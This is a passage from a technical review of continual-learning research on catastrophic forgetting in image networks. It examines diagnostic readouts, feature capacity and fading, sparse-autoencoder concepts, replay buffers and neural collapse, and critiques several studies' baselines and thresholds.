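The 45.1% baseline depends on how the networks and readouts were trained. Yong and colleagues started the CIFAR-10 networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, so the networks trained "from scratch" had never seen the deleted class but had already learned from a hundred other classes of photographs, which must have taught them many useful features. They also trained each readout for only ten passes with a small step size, and longer training might raise the baseline. For other measures, they trained ten networks without the class to see how much such networks vary. A diagnostic baseline also needs to be measured across several networks before anyone can interpret small differences from it.

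### An output accuracy of zero

Trivedi and Melwani trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to exactly 0%, while the accuracy of a new readout of its representation fell only from 61.6% to 46.8%. They concluded that catastrophic forgetting is primarily a failure to access knowledge that the network still has.

A network guessing among the first task's ten classes would get about 100 of the 1,000 test images right, and even a badly misaligned readout would be unlikely to get every image wrong. The most likely explanation for the score of zero is that the network's output covered all 100 classes, while the new readout, trained on first-task data, covered only ten. The paper doesn't give the number of classes for either.

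A network with a shared head could easily fall to zero accuracy on old tasks. While it trains on new classes, the target score for every old class is zero, so training pushes the old scores down. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* derives this suppression for a squared-error loss and shows that it affects both the readout and the features that feed it. After the tenth task, the network would label every image as one of the newest classes, whatever its representation contained.

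*The Stable Recovery Manifold* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026), the follow-up paper, supports this reading. It reports that the output accuracy of a similar network fell from 77.0% to 9.4%, about the guessing level for ten classes. It calls the set-up class-incremental, which implies a choice among all the classes so far, but describes the head as task-specific. If the output in the first study had also chosen among ten classes and ended near 10%, the gap between it and the new readout would have been about 37 points instead of 46.8. That is still large and in line with what others have found, but about 10 points of the original figure probably come from testing the two readouts differently.

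The results by layer are a clearer warning about baselines.

| Block | New readout, after the first task | New readout, after the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| 4 (just below the readout) | 61.6% | 46.8% |

Trivedi and Melwani take the early blocks' high final scores as evidence that knowledge of the first task survived there, but those blocks may hold general image features that owe little to that task. The first block already scored higher than the last block, and higher than the network's own 54.8%, before any forgetting could have happened. In the ResNet studied by Davari and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy rose steadily with depth. Training on the nine later tasks even raised the early blocks' scores on the first task by about 2 points, which is the kind of transfer that the objection describes.

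We can't tell how much of the last block's 46.8% readout score is memory of the first task without comparing it to the score of an untrained network or of one trained only on the nine later tasks. Trivedi and Melwani divide 46.8% by the original 61.6% and report that 76% survived. But suppose a network trained only on the later tasks would score 45%. Then the first task contributed 16.6 points to the original score, and 1.8 of those points, or 11%, remained.

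The researchers acknowledge that a successful readout doesn't automatically show that knowledge remains, and they offer three kinds of evidence. Saved copies of the network provide no evidence about the final network. They describe the "classifier reset" as a stronger test than a linear readout, but it is the same test, a new linear layer trained on first-task data with the backbone frozen. It scored 41.5% and the other readout scored 46.8%, so the way they trained the readout made a difference of more than 5 percentage points.

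The follow-up paper has a similar problem. It reports that a readout needs only about eight of the representation's 512 directions to keep 90% of its accuracy on the first task, and that this number stays between seven and nine throughout the sequence. Trivedi and Melwani infer that the old knowledge occupies a small, stable part of the representation. But a linear readout for ten classes has only ten rows of weights, and only the differences between its scores affect the answer, so it never needs more than nine directions, even for a task the network has never seen.

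## What happens to individual features when a network learns a new task?

When a network learns a new task, its existing features can change direction, weaken or strengthen. A diagnostic readout measures the combined effect of these changes, so it cannot show which features changed or how. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Sergi Masip and colleagues present a theory of forgetting that tracks individual features.

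The theory rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a layer encodes each feature as a direction in its activation space. A feature might be curvature, for example, or the colour yellow. The representation of an input x is then a weighted sum,

h(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ.

The feature vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes feature i. The activation fᵢ(x), which is never negative, measures how much of feature i is present in x. A layer can encode more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. The feature vectors then can't all be at right angles, so a readout along one of them also picks up some of the others.

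### Allocated capacity

The allocated capacity of a feature measures how far it has a direction to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the features, including i. If the activations vary independently and by equal amounts, Cᵢ is the share of the variance along φᵢ that comes from feature i.

Two feature vectors of length 1 at 90 degrees to each other have a dot product of 0, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0) = 1. At 45 degrees, their squared dot product is ½, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3.

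Masip and colleagues also measure how strongly a readout with weights w responds to a feature. They call this the probe-feature alignment ("probe" is their word for a readout):

γᵢ = w·φᵢ.

It is the amount by which the readout's output rises when the activation of feature i rises by 1.

Any change in a feature vector combines a rotation with a change in length. The table shows how several such changes affect two features that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The old readout, w = (1, 0), at first responds only to feature 1.

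| Change | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 2 | Old readout's alignment with feature 1 | Old readout's alignment with feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 turns 45° towards feature 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The same, and feature 1 shrinks by half | 1/3 | 8/9 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Both features turn 90° together | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both features shrink by half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

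The second row shows what the paper calls overlap, and the third adds fading. Fading reduces a feature's capacity only if the feature overlaps with others, and those others gain capacity as it fades. In the last two rows, the features keep all their capacity, but the old readout no longer responds to them correctly. This is readout misalignment, as in the four-image example with the 90-degree rotation.

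In the second and third rows, a new readout can still recover feature 1 perfectly, so Masip and colleagues go too far in treating lost capacity as irrecoverable forgetting. After the overlap, a readout with weights (1, −1) responds to feature 1 with strength 1 and to feature 2 with strength 0. After the fading, weights (2, −2) do the same, but larger weights also amplify any noise in the representation.

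Overlap does more harm when features outnumber units. With a third feature in the same two dimensions, a readout generally can't respond to one feature and ignore both others. Low capacity is therefore a warning that a feature may be hard to recover, but it doesn't measure information loss, defined here as the drop in a diagnostic readout's accuracy.

### How a new task moves the features

Masip and colleagues analysed a simple model to find out when features change. The model has a single output, ŷ = w·h, and training adjusts its feature vectors directly. A feature's contribution to a task, βᵢ, is the average of y·fᵢ over the task's inputs, where y is the correct output. It is positive if the feature tends to be active when y is positive, and negative if the feature tends to be active when y is negative.

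The gradient of the squared error ½(ŷ − y)² with respect to φᵢ is (ŷ − y)fᵢw. Its average depends on the quantity

eᵢ = average of (y − ŷ)fᵢ = βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼMᵢⱼ,

where Mᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, which is large when two features are often active together. One step of gradient descent then changes each feature vector and the readout by

Δφᵢ = ηeᵢw and Δw = η Σᵢ eᵢφᵢ.

If the output is too low when feature i is active, eᵢ is positive, so the feature vector and the readout move towards each other. If the output is too high, they move apart.

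Suppose a feature is at (0, 1), the new task's readout is at (1, 0), eᵢ is 1 and the step size η is 0.1. After one step the feature is at (0.1, 1) and the readout is at (1, 0.1).

If the new task's inputs never activate a feature, then βᵢ and every Mᵢⱼ are zero for that feature, so eᵢ is zero and the feature vector doesn't change. The old task therefore fares best when the two tasks share no features, because training on the new task then changes none of the old task's feature vectors.

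Features that both tasks activate also keep their alignment with the old readout if the two readouts are at right angles. A step on the new task changes the alignment for feature i by ηeᵢ(w_old·w_new), which is zero in this case. But this may not last, because the new readout moves too. In the example, an old readout at (0, 1) still has an alignment of exactly 1 after the first step, but the new readout has moved to (1, 0.1). The two are no longer at right angles, so the next step will change the old alignment.

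For the worst case, suppose both tasks activate the same features to the same degree and use the same readout. At the end of training on the old task, the network's output matches what that task needs, so Σⱼ γⱼMᵢⱼ equals the old contribution. The first step on the new task therefore has

eᵢ = βᵢ(new) − βᵢ(old).

The difference between a feature's contributions to the new and old tasks, βᵢ(new) − βᵢ(old), is zero if the feature contributes equally to both. If the feature is active in the new task but irrelevant to it, the difference is −βᵢ(old). If its contribution reverses, the difference is −2βᵢ(old). If training continues until the features fit the new task, the rise in the old loss grows with the square of the difference, so a reversed contribution raises the old loss four times as much as an irrelevant feature does.

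This calculation treats the readout as fixed, which exaggerates the conflict. A network with a separate, trainable readout for the new task could reverse the sign of that readout without changing the features.

### Weight decay, depth and the number of readouts

Several common training practices weaken the protection that features have in the best case. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it also shrinks feature vectors that the new task never uses. If each step multiplies these vectors by 0.9999, they lose 63% of their length over 10,000 steps.

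Depth also weakens the protection of features that the new task doesn't use. In the simple model, each feature has its own vector, which training can leave untouched. In a network with two or more layers, the upper layers process all the features with the same weights, so a change that suits the new task's features can also move an old feature that no new input activates.

The number of readouts matters because each training step moves feature vectors only along the directions of the new task's readouts. In a 20-unit layer, a step with one readout leaves 19 dimensions unchanged, whereas a step with 20 readouts in independent directions can change all 20.

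Training a shared head with a squared-error loss also suppresses the features used to score the old classes. Masip and colleagues show that under cross-entropy, the strength of this suppression depends on the probability the network gives to the old class. The suppression becomes negligible once the network confidently assigns the new images to new classes, so cross-entropy may cause milder forgetting of features.

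### Experiments with known features

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial regression tasks in which they knew every feature in advance. Their model encoded 80 features in 20 units and learned five tasks in a row, with five readouts per task. Each feature was active in 10% of the inputs, so an input activated eight features on average. The capacities of the features in a layer can't add up to more than its number of units, so the average capacity could be at most a quarter.

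They first compared two extremes. In one, each task activated its own separate set of features. In the other, every task activated all the features but depended on only some of them. The second extreme caused more forgetting. The old features lost capacity through overlap and fading, and the old readouts responded more and more to features irrelevant to their tasks.

They then varied how many features the tasks shared and whether the shared features contributed in the same way. They scored performance as 1/(1 + mean squared error). The table shows the average share of the original score lost on old tasks, with the old readouts and with newly fitted linear ones. A dash marks results the paper doesn't give as numbers.

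| Features shared | Contributions to the two tasks | Lost with the old readout | Lost with a new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Near 0 | — |
| Half | Shared features irrelevant to the new task | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| All | Opposite | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| All | Old features irrelevant to the new task | 0.36 | — |
| All | The same | 0.21 | Near 0 |

The first row confirms the best case. The worst case only partly matches the theory, which predicted that irrelevant features would cause a quarter as much forgetting as opposed ones. Irrelevant features actually caused slightly more forgetting than opposed ones. Masip and colleagues suggest that nothing in training preserves a feature that is active but useless. The trainable readouts may also have reduced the conflict between opposite contributions, as described above.

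A new readout avoids about half the loss on conflicting tasks, in the cases where the table gives both figures. This share is smaller than in most of the image classifiers tested with diagnostic readouts, but the layer here was deliberately made too small for its features.

When the tasks agreed completely, the old readouts lost 21% of their score even though the features remained almost perfectly readable. Training on the later tasks had lengthened the feature vectors by about 44%, so the old readouts gave answers that were too large. CKA stayed high because it ignores uniform scaling. A classifier would be less affected by this kind of misalignment, because multiplying all its scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest. Only the readout's fixed offsets, which don't grow with the features, could change its answer.

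In the case of opposite contributions, the features gained both capacity and length, yet information was lost, and new readouts scored 16% lower. With 80 features in 20 units, a readout cannot exclude every unwanted feature separately, so it has to rely on their effects partly cancelling. The new tasks rearranged the features so that these effects cancelled less well for the old tasks. Capacity describes each feature on its own, so it may not reflect damage to the arrangement as a whole.

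Adding layers made the forgetting worse. Masip and colleagues added layers without nonlinearities, so the deeper networks could not represent more functions than the shallow one. Depth destroyed most of the features' capacity when the tasks shared all their features. With separate features, capacity fell only a little, but the feature vectors grew and the old readouts still failed. Adding readouts also increased the loss of capacity when the tasks shared features.

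### Strong features resist overlap

Overlap doesn't harm all features equally. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski and colleagues also used artificial data with known features, but trained with replay and let the network learn its representation through several nonlinear layers. For each feature, they measured its strength R, which is the length of its vector, and its superposition S, which is the sum of the squared projections of all the other feature vectors onto its direction.

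These two numbers determine allocated capacity. Dividing the top and bottom of the capacity formula by R² gives

C = R²/(R² + S).

Wasilewski and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts how fast a feature's strength (R) changes from its current strength, its overlap with other features (S) and the time since the network first encountered it. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others, which have the least capacity, lost the most strength. Strong features remained strong even when they overlapped heavily. Newly learned features were the most fragile and became more stable with time.

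Sparser features, which are active in fewer inputs, overlapped more but did not necessarily fade. These results fit Masip's account and suggest that a loss of capacity may lead to further loss, because weak, overlapped features are the most likely to weaken further. The evidence is indirect, because the study tracked the strength of features without linking it to accuracy on old tasks. The coefficients of the fitted equation also varied between runs, although the signs of its main terms did not.

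### A Vision Transformer

No one knows the features of a real image network in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. Masip and colleagues did this for a small Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The network had six layers and 128 units per representation. They trained it on five tasks of two CIFAR-10 classes each, with a separate head for each task and 100 passes through that task's images.

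They estimated the features with a crosscoder, a small network whose shared encoder converts an image's representations from all five checkpoints into 192 feature activations. The crosscoder keeps only the six largest activations for each image. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then approximates that checkpoint's representation from the shared activations. Each decoder has one vector per feature, so comparing the decoders shows how a feature's vector changed direction or length between tasks.

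For each task, Masip and colleagues followed the five features with the largest product of contribution and alignment. These features are both useful for the task and strongly used by its readout. As the network learned new tasks, its accuracy on old ones fell, and the old tasks' features became shorter and less aligned with their readouts. The features' capacities hardly changed when calculated without differences in length, so the features mainly faded and became misaligned rather than overlapping more. Weight decay can't explain the fading, because the researchers trained the network without it.

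The features most important to the first task, dogs versus trucks, included some that seemed to respond to backgrounds such as grass and asphalt. They stayed active throughout the later tasks, but their contributions changed greatly. This resembles the harmful case in the theory, in which a new task activates old features without using them as the old task did.

To distinguish fading from misalignment, Masip and colleagues built a replacement head for each old task by adding up the feature vectors as they stood after later training, weighted by the features' original importance. If the features had only rotated away from the old readout, this head should have restored the old accuracy. It did for the first task but helped the others only slightly, so the researchers concluded that fading was the main cause of the decline. The first task was unusual because the second task, cats versus automobiles,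 also required telling an animal from a vehicle, which seems to have strengthened the shared features.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. The replacement head was built by a fixed procedure, and a linear readout fitted to old images might have done much better, for instance by giving faded features larger weights. Shrinking every feature equally would hardly affect a classifier, so fading must have caused harm by weakening useful features relative to others, which a new readout can often correct. The crosscoder may also exaggerate the fading, because its training penalises long decoder vectors, especially for features that only some checkpoints use.

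Even in one small network, the kind of damage depended on the head. When all the classes shared one head, alignment and feature length fell less sharply, but capacity measured without regard to length changed more with new tasks, which suggests that features overlapped.

In two earlier layers, the features gained length and capacity during training. Ramasesh and colleagues had attributed most forgetting to the deeper layers and described the lower ones as stable. The new result suggests that the lower layers may improve, which agrees with the small rises in diagnostic accuracy that other researchers measured in the early blocks of image networks. One last-layer feature, which seemed to detect flat surfaces such as floors, was important to the first task but had faded by the fifth. By then, a middle-layer feature for what looked like the same pattern had become important. Masip and colleagues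 call these findings preliminary because they come from one small network and a short sequence of tasks.

### Five outcomes for a concept

Filus and colleagues asked how much of the apparent damage to features is reversible. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation into many features, of which only a few are active at once. A crosscoder does this too, but a sparse autoencoder is fitted to a single checkpoint. They fitted one to the network right after it learned a task, then kept it fixed and fed it the representations that later checkpoints produced for images from that task. They call its features "concepts", but stress that these are only stand-ins for ideas a person would recognise. Some corresponded to clear patterns, such as penguins or brown, furry objects.

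A concept counts as active for a task if its activation exceeds its own average on at least 5% of the task's training images. If a concept stops being active after later training, the representation may have lost it, or it may have moved to where the autoencoder no longer detects it. To test the second possibility, Filus and colleagues fitted a linear map,

T(h_new) = Wh_new + b,

that brings each old-task image's new representation as close as possible to its earlier one. They fitted the map on training images, applied it to test images, and passed the translated representations through the same autoencoder.

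Each concept that was active right after the old task then falls under one or more of five headings:

- Retained: the concept is still active in the new representation, without translation.
- Seemingly deleted: it is no longer active in the untranslated representation.
- Recovered: it was seemingly deleted, but becomes active again after translation.
- Decodable: it doesn't become active again, but a linear classifier trained on the new representation can predict to some extent which images originally activated it.
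- Lost: neither translation nor the classifier finds it.

The last three divide up the seemingly deleted concepts.

### Benchmarks and results

Filus and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on three task sequences and gave the networks the task label at test time. One sequence split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each. The other two used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. One had two tasks and the other had ten, with 20 classes per task.

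They compared plain training with three methods designed to reduce forgetting. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep giving its earlier outputs on new images. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. DER++ replays stored images and also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on them. The table gives the networks' own accuracy on the two CIFAR-10 tasks.

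| Training method | First task, before the second | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |

EWC's penalty has no effect on the first task because there is no earlier task to protect. Other training settings must have caused its low accuracy there, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods.

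On the two-task sequences, the share of concepts that seemed deleted was largest with plain training and EWC, and smaller with DER++ and LwF. Many of these concepts reappeared after translation, and with LwF on Tiny ImageNet, almost none were still missing. With DER++ on CIFAR-10, the number of active concepts rose after the second task, perhaps because replay added to the features in use.

Over a sequence of ten tasks, the share of concepts that appeared to be deleted grew as the network learned more tasks. Translation greatly reduced this share for every method, but it recovered somewhat fewer concepts late in the sequence, except with Learning without Forgetting (LwF).

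The classifiers that predicted missing concepts did clearly better for networks trained with LwF or EWC than for networks trained with DER++ or plain training. EWC's result is surprising because its networks lost about as much output accuracy as those with plain training. DER++ networks had good output accuracy, but their concepts were harder to predict. Output accuracy therefore does not show how well a network has kept its finer features.

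Under the strictest definition of a lost concept, Filus and colleagues found none. They concluded that past knowledge in these networks is often "not lost but hidden".

### Incomplete recovery

Filus and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers for the old classes to the original representations and applied them, unchanged, to the new representations. Accuracy fell. Translation restored most of the lost accuracy, but recovery was complete only for LwF. On the ten-task sequence, translation restored less accuracy for plain training, EWC and DER++ as more tasks followed.

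If later training had only misaligned the old representations, changing them in an invertible linear way, a linear map could undo the change exactly and leave no gap. When even the best linear map leaves a gap, training must have changed the representations in a way that no linear map can fully undo. The backbone may have merged or nearly merged old representations, or changed them nonlinearly.

But the gap is an upper estimate of the information loss. The fitted map may not be the best one, because fitting it for a 512-unit representation means estimating more than 260,000 numbers from a limited set of images. More importantly, the map is fitted to restore the whole representation, including details the old task doesn't need, and it restores the directions with the most variation best. Applying the old classifier to the translated representation is one linear readout of the new representation.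 The best new linear readout must therefore fit the old task at least as well, and could close more of the gap.

Translation is thus a more lenient test than Procrustes alignment but a stricter one than a diagnostic readout. This may also partly explain the contrast with Masip's Vision Transformer. Translation can reverse fading, which is a linear change, unless a feature has become too weak to distinguish from noise and other features. The replacement head could not rescale faded features as freely.

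The nonlinear map mentioned earlier gave no significant gain, but a better one might still find hidden information and close the gap. The map was a three-layer network, which can closely imitate a linear map, yet it did slightly worse than the linear one in most cases. This suggests that it was harder to fit.

### When does a concept count as lost?

The finding that no concept was lost depends on a very lenient threshold. Filus and colleagues call a concept decodable if the classifier's F1 score is above zero. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that contain the concept, with recall, the share of images containing the concept that the classifier flags. The score is above zero if the classifier correctly flags even one image.

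Even random guessing meets this threshold. Suppose a concept was originally active in 5% of the images, and each image is flagged or not by a coin toss. About 5% of the flagged images will be correct, and about half of the active images will be flagged, so F1 will be about 0.09. The concept therefore counts as decodable under this rule, even though the coin tosses contain no information about it.

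Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on images that activated the concept and the accuracy on images that didn't. It is a better guide because guessing scores 50%. Filus and colleagues describe one decodable concept with an F1 of 0.28 and a balanced accuracy of 75%. That is well above chance, so the representation kept some information about the concept, but with such a low F1, most of the flagged images could be false positives. They acknowledge that a very low F1 may mean only marginal recovery, and that partly degraded concepts can be effectively forgotten for a linear readout.

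The "retained" and "recovered" categories are also lenient because a concept only has to be active in enough images, not in the same images as before. Filus and colleagues checked some examples by comparing the nine images that activated a concept most strongly before the next task with the nine that did so afterward. For most concepts the two sets looked alike, though a picture of a girl in a sombrero had joined the top images for a concept that had mainly responded to bison, grass and water.

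Neither the translation test nor the concept classifiers included a control network that never learned the old task. As with diagnostic readouts, some of the recovery may come from features the network did not learn from the old task. Fitting a linear map to such a control network would show how much of the recovery they explain.

Both research groups also assume that each feature is a single direction, but some evidently are not. Masip and colleagues cite work on language models in which the days of the week take up more than one dimension. An autoencoder can split such a feature into pieces or miss part of it, and the pieces might seem to fade or disappear when the whole feature has only changed shape. The autoencoders that Filus and colleagues fitted explained more than 60% of the variation in the representations, so up to 40% could lie outside the concepts they tracked.

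Even imperfect concepts may be useful for reducing forgetting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) fit a new autoencoder after each task and use it to find the directions in which moving a stored image's representation would strongly change its concepts. They penalise movement in those directions during later tasks. Starting from a pretrained Vision Transformer, they combined this penalty with replay and reached a final accuracy on CIFAR-100 that was 12 percentage points higher than that of the best standard method they tested. The gains on two harder image sets were about 5 and 3 points. However, their method also kept an extra set of stored images after every task, which the standard methods did not have.

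## Which continual learning methods protect the representation, and which the readout?

Replaying a few stored images per class keeps old classes separable in the representation, but a head shared by all tasks needs far more stored images to classify those classes well. Distillation, which trains a network to keep giving its earlier outputs, mainly helps the representation, while last-layer correction changes only the readout.

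### How large a replay buffer has to be

Lanzillotta and colleagues compared output accuracy with the accuracy of new readouts in four set-ups, each with ten tasks and three random seeds.

| Images | Network | Passes through the first task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 200 |
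| CUB-200 (birds) | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 80 |

The store of old images, called the buffer, held the same percentage of every task's training set, and this percentage ranged from zero to nearly 100% across experiments. Many of the detailed measurements used 5% for CIFAR-100, or 25 of the 500 images in each class, and 10% for the bird images. Every training batch drew equally from all the tasks so far, however few images of the old tasks were stored.

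Small replay buffers prevented most of the information loss. Output accuracy recovered much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between retained information and accuracy closed only when the buffer held almost all the old data. The pretrained networks lost hardly any information even with very little replay. The gap also appeared with three variants of replay, including one that stores the network's earlier outputs along with the images.

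Lanzillotta and colleagues give exact figures for a network with an extra layer of only ten units just below the head. The network learned four tasks of 25 CIFAR-100 classes each, with 5% replay. The table shows how many percentage points of its forgetting came from each of the two causes.

| Scenario | Drop in output accuracy | Information loss | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
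| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

In this network, a small buffer did not prevent information loss. The narrow layer probably contributed, since it leaves little room for old features beside new ones. The class-incremental row may also overstate misalignment. The head had 25 possible classes after the first task and 100 after the last, so its accuracy would have fallen somewhat even without forgetting.

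### Neural collapse

Lanzillotta and colleagues explain the gap through neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The representations of each class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as possible. The readout's weights for each class then line up with that class's point.

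Let μ_c be the mean representation of class c's training images, and let m_c be μ_c minus the mean over all K classes. As training continues,

- the average of ‖h(x) − μ_c‖² over the images of class c goes to 0;
- the vectors m_c approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1);
- the readout weights w_c become proportional to m_c.

Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, and four form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

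The same pattern appeared when the networks learned tasks in sequence. All the classes learned so far formed one such arrangement when the networks used a shared head and balanced replay. With separate heads, each task's classes formed their own arrangement, with no fixed position relative to the others.

The images used in training collapse in this way, but other images of the same class remain more spread out. The images in the buffer collapse more tightly when the buffer is smaller.

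### Many boundaries fit a small buffer

In the four-image example, class A lies at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and class B at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Suppose the buffer holds other images of A and B, which training has collapsed to (2, 0) and (−2, 0). A readout that uses the sign of x₁ labels the stored images and the other four correctly. A readout that uses the sign of x₁ + 3x₂ gives the stored images the same scores, 2 and −2, but mislabels (2, −1) and (−2, 1). The buffer provides no basis for choosing the better readout, because the stored images do not vary along x₂.

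A diagnostic readout avoids this problem because it trains on the full old dataset, which shows how each class spreads. The mean of the stored images is also misleading, because in small buffers it lies further from the centre than the mean of the whole class.

To test how much these errors matter, Lanzillotta and colleagues built linear readouts for Tiny ImageNet directly from each class's mean and a shared covariance matrix, which describes how far the representations spread in each direction. Ignoring the covariance sharply lowered accuracy, and replacing the true means with the buffer's means lowered it further. A readout built from the buffer's own means and covariance did worse than the network's head.

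These results show that a small buffer does not reliably show where the boundaries should go, but they are weaker evidence about how the network's own head fails. In the example, weight decay would gradually remove the useless weight of 3 on x₂ unless something else maintained it, such as a new task that uses that direction.

### Classes with no stored images

Without replay, old classes come to resemble classes the network has never seen. After collapse, the readout responds only to directions spanned by the current classes' m_c vectors, which Lanzillotta and colleagues call the active subspace. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the old classes' means lost nearly all their length in this subspace soon after a new task began, and became as short there as the means of classes from future tasks.

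Any remaining difference between the old classes' means therefore lies outside the active subspace. According to the theory, the loss no longer affects that part of the representation, h⊥, so only weight decay changes it:

h⊥ after one step = (1 − ηλ) h⊥,

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The CIFAR-100 ResNet had η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, so each step keeps 99.999% of the signal. One task lasts about 15,800 steps, which would leave 85% of the signal, and nine such tasks would leave 24%.

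These figures are rough because the derivation treats the representation as proportional to the weights. In a plain network with L layers and no offsets, multiplying every layer's weights by 1 − ηλ multiplies the output by (1 − ηλ)ᴸ, so the output shrinks faster than the weights. Batch normalisation can cancel the effect of shrinking the weights that feed into it.

To connect this signal with separability, the theory uses a signal-to-noise ratio for two classes,

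SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (total variance of the two classes).

For two old classes without replay, s steps after collapse, the SNR is proportional to

1 / (β/(1 − ηλ)²ˢ + 1),

where β is the squared length of the current classes' m_c vectors. Weight decay has two opposing effects on this ratio. It erases the old signal, but it also keeps β from growing, which limits the noise.

With replay, the theory models each old class as a mixture in which a share π behaves like collapsed training data and the rest behaves like unseen data. After long training, the signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to π²/(1 − π)², which is above zero for any non-empty replay buffer.

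### What the theorems assume

The theorems describe networks that have trained until collapse, in small steps and, if they use replay, with balanced batches. They also assume that, without replay, the old classes' means have no component at all in the active subspace. The mixture is a hypothesis about how replay works, not something that Lanzillotta and colleagues derive. (The proof gives it the variance of a weighted sum, which is smaller than that of a true mixture, but correcting this would not remove the guarantee.)

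A guarantee that the ratio stays above zero is also weak, because π²/(1 − π)² is only 0.012 when π is 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that replay preserves some separability, but only the experiments support the claim that small buffers preserve most of it.

One step in the proof is doubtful for deep networks. It takes the claim that the loss leaves h⊥ unchanged for the training images and extends it to old images outside the training set. But an update that fits the network to new images can also change its representations of old ones, as in Masip and colleagues' analysis of deeper networks.

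One of the paper's experiments also counts against part of the theory. The formula predicts that growth in β makes old classes less separable, and β did grow when new tasks added head weights. Giving the new weights the same average length as the existing ones stopped the growth but hardly changed forgetting.

### The disagreement over separate heads

Lanzillotta and colleagues found a much smaller gap with separate heads than with a shared one. Yet the 2022 and 2023 studies used separate heads and found that misalignment caused most of the drop. Differences in the use of replay may explain this, since stored images keep the old heads in training while the backbone changes. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* can help check this because it includes both replay and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a distillation method. The table splits forgetting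 on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks as before, assuming that a new readout would at first have performed as well as the network's own head.

| Training | Output accuracy, before and at the end | New readout, at the end | Misalignment | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2% → 20.8% | 64.8% | 44.0 points (72%) | 17.4 points (28%) |
| LwF | 82.1% → 36.2% | 70.1% | 33.9 points (74%) | 12.0 points (26%) |
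| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7% → 52.1% | 74.2% | 22.1 points (72%) | 8.5 points (28%) |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4% → 61.3% | 76.0% | 14.7 points (70%) | 6.4 points (30%) |

Replay shrinks the gap in absolute terms, but misalignment still accounts for about 70% of the forgetting. In the modified network with separate heads, misalignment accounted for only 19%, although the buffer was about the same size (5% of the data, compared with 4% when storing 20 images per class). Replay alone therefore does not explain the disagreement. The ten-unit layer may have increased information loss in the modified network. The longer training in the main experiments, where the ResNet made 200 passes through the first task instead of 50, may also have contributed to the disagreement.

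The table also suggests that replay may protect the representation more than the readout mainly when tasks share a head. With separate heads, replaying five images per class reduced the damage to each by about half.

In a shared head, old and new classes also compete. In *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, Gu, Shim and Shkurti trained a shared-head ResNet-18 sequentially on CIFAR-100, with replay from a buffer of 500 images, five per class. It scored 20.3% when choosing among all 100 classes and 72.4% when choosing among the ten in the right task. Guessing is easier among ten classes, but a network trained on all the tasks together improved much less, from 70.7% to 91.4%. So the sequentially trained network could often tell apart the classes within a task even when it gave a class from another task a higher score.

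### Regularisation, distillation and masking

Hess and colleagues compared several kinds of method on their sequence of 19 MiniImageNet tasks, with a separate head for each task. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) penalises changes to important weights, as Elastic Weight Consolidation does. PackNet removes 75% of the weights after each task, retrains the rest, and reserves them for that task with a mask. DER, like DER++, adds distillation to replay.

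The table gives the accuracy of new readouts right after each task, averaged over the tasks. It also gives the gain on a task outside the sequence, measured from an untrained network to the end of training.

| Method | Accuracy right after learning | Gain on the unseen task, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5% | 24.7 |
| Replay, 50 images per class | 81.4% | 29.8 |
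| Replay, 100 images per class | 82.1% | 30.9 |
| DER, 20 images per class | 82.6% | 27.1 |
| MAS | 79.2% | 25.9 |
| LwF | 85.2% | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2% | 19.5 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 86.4% | 36.5 |

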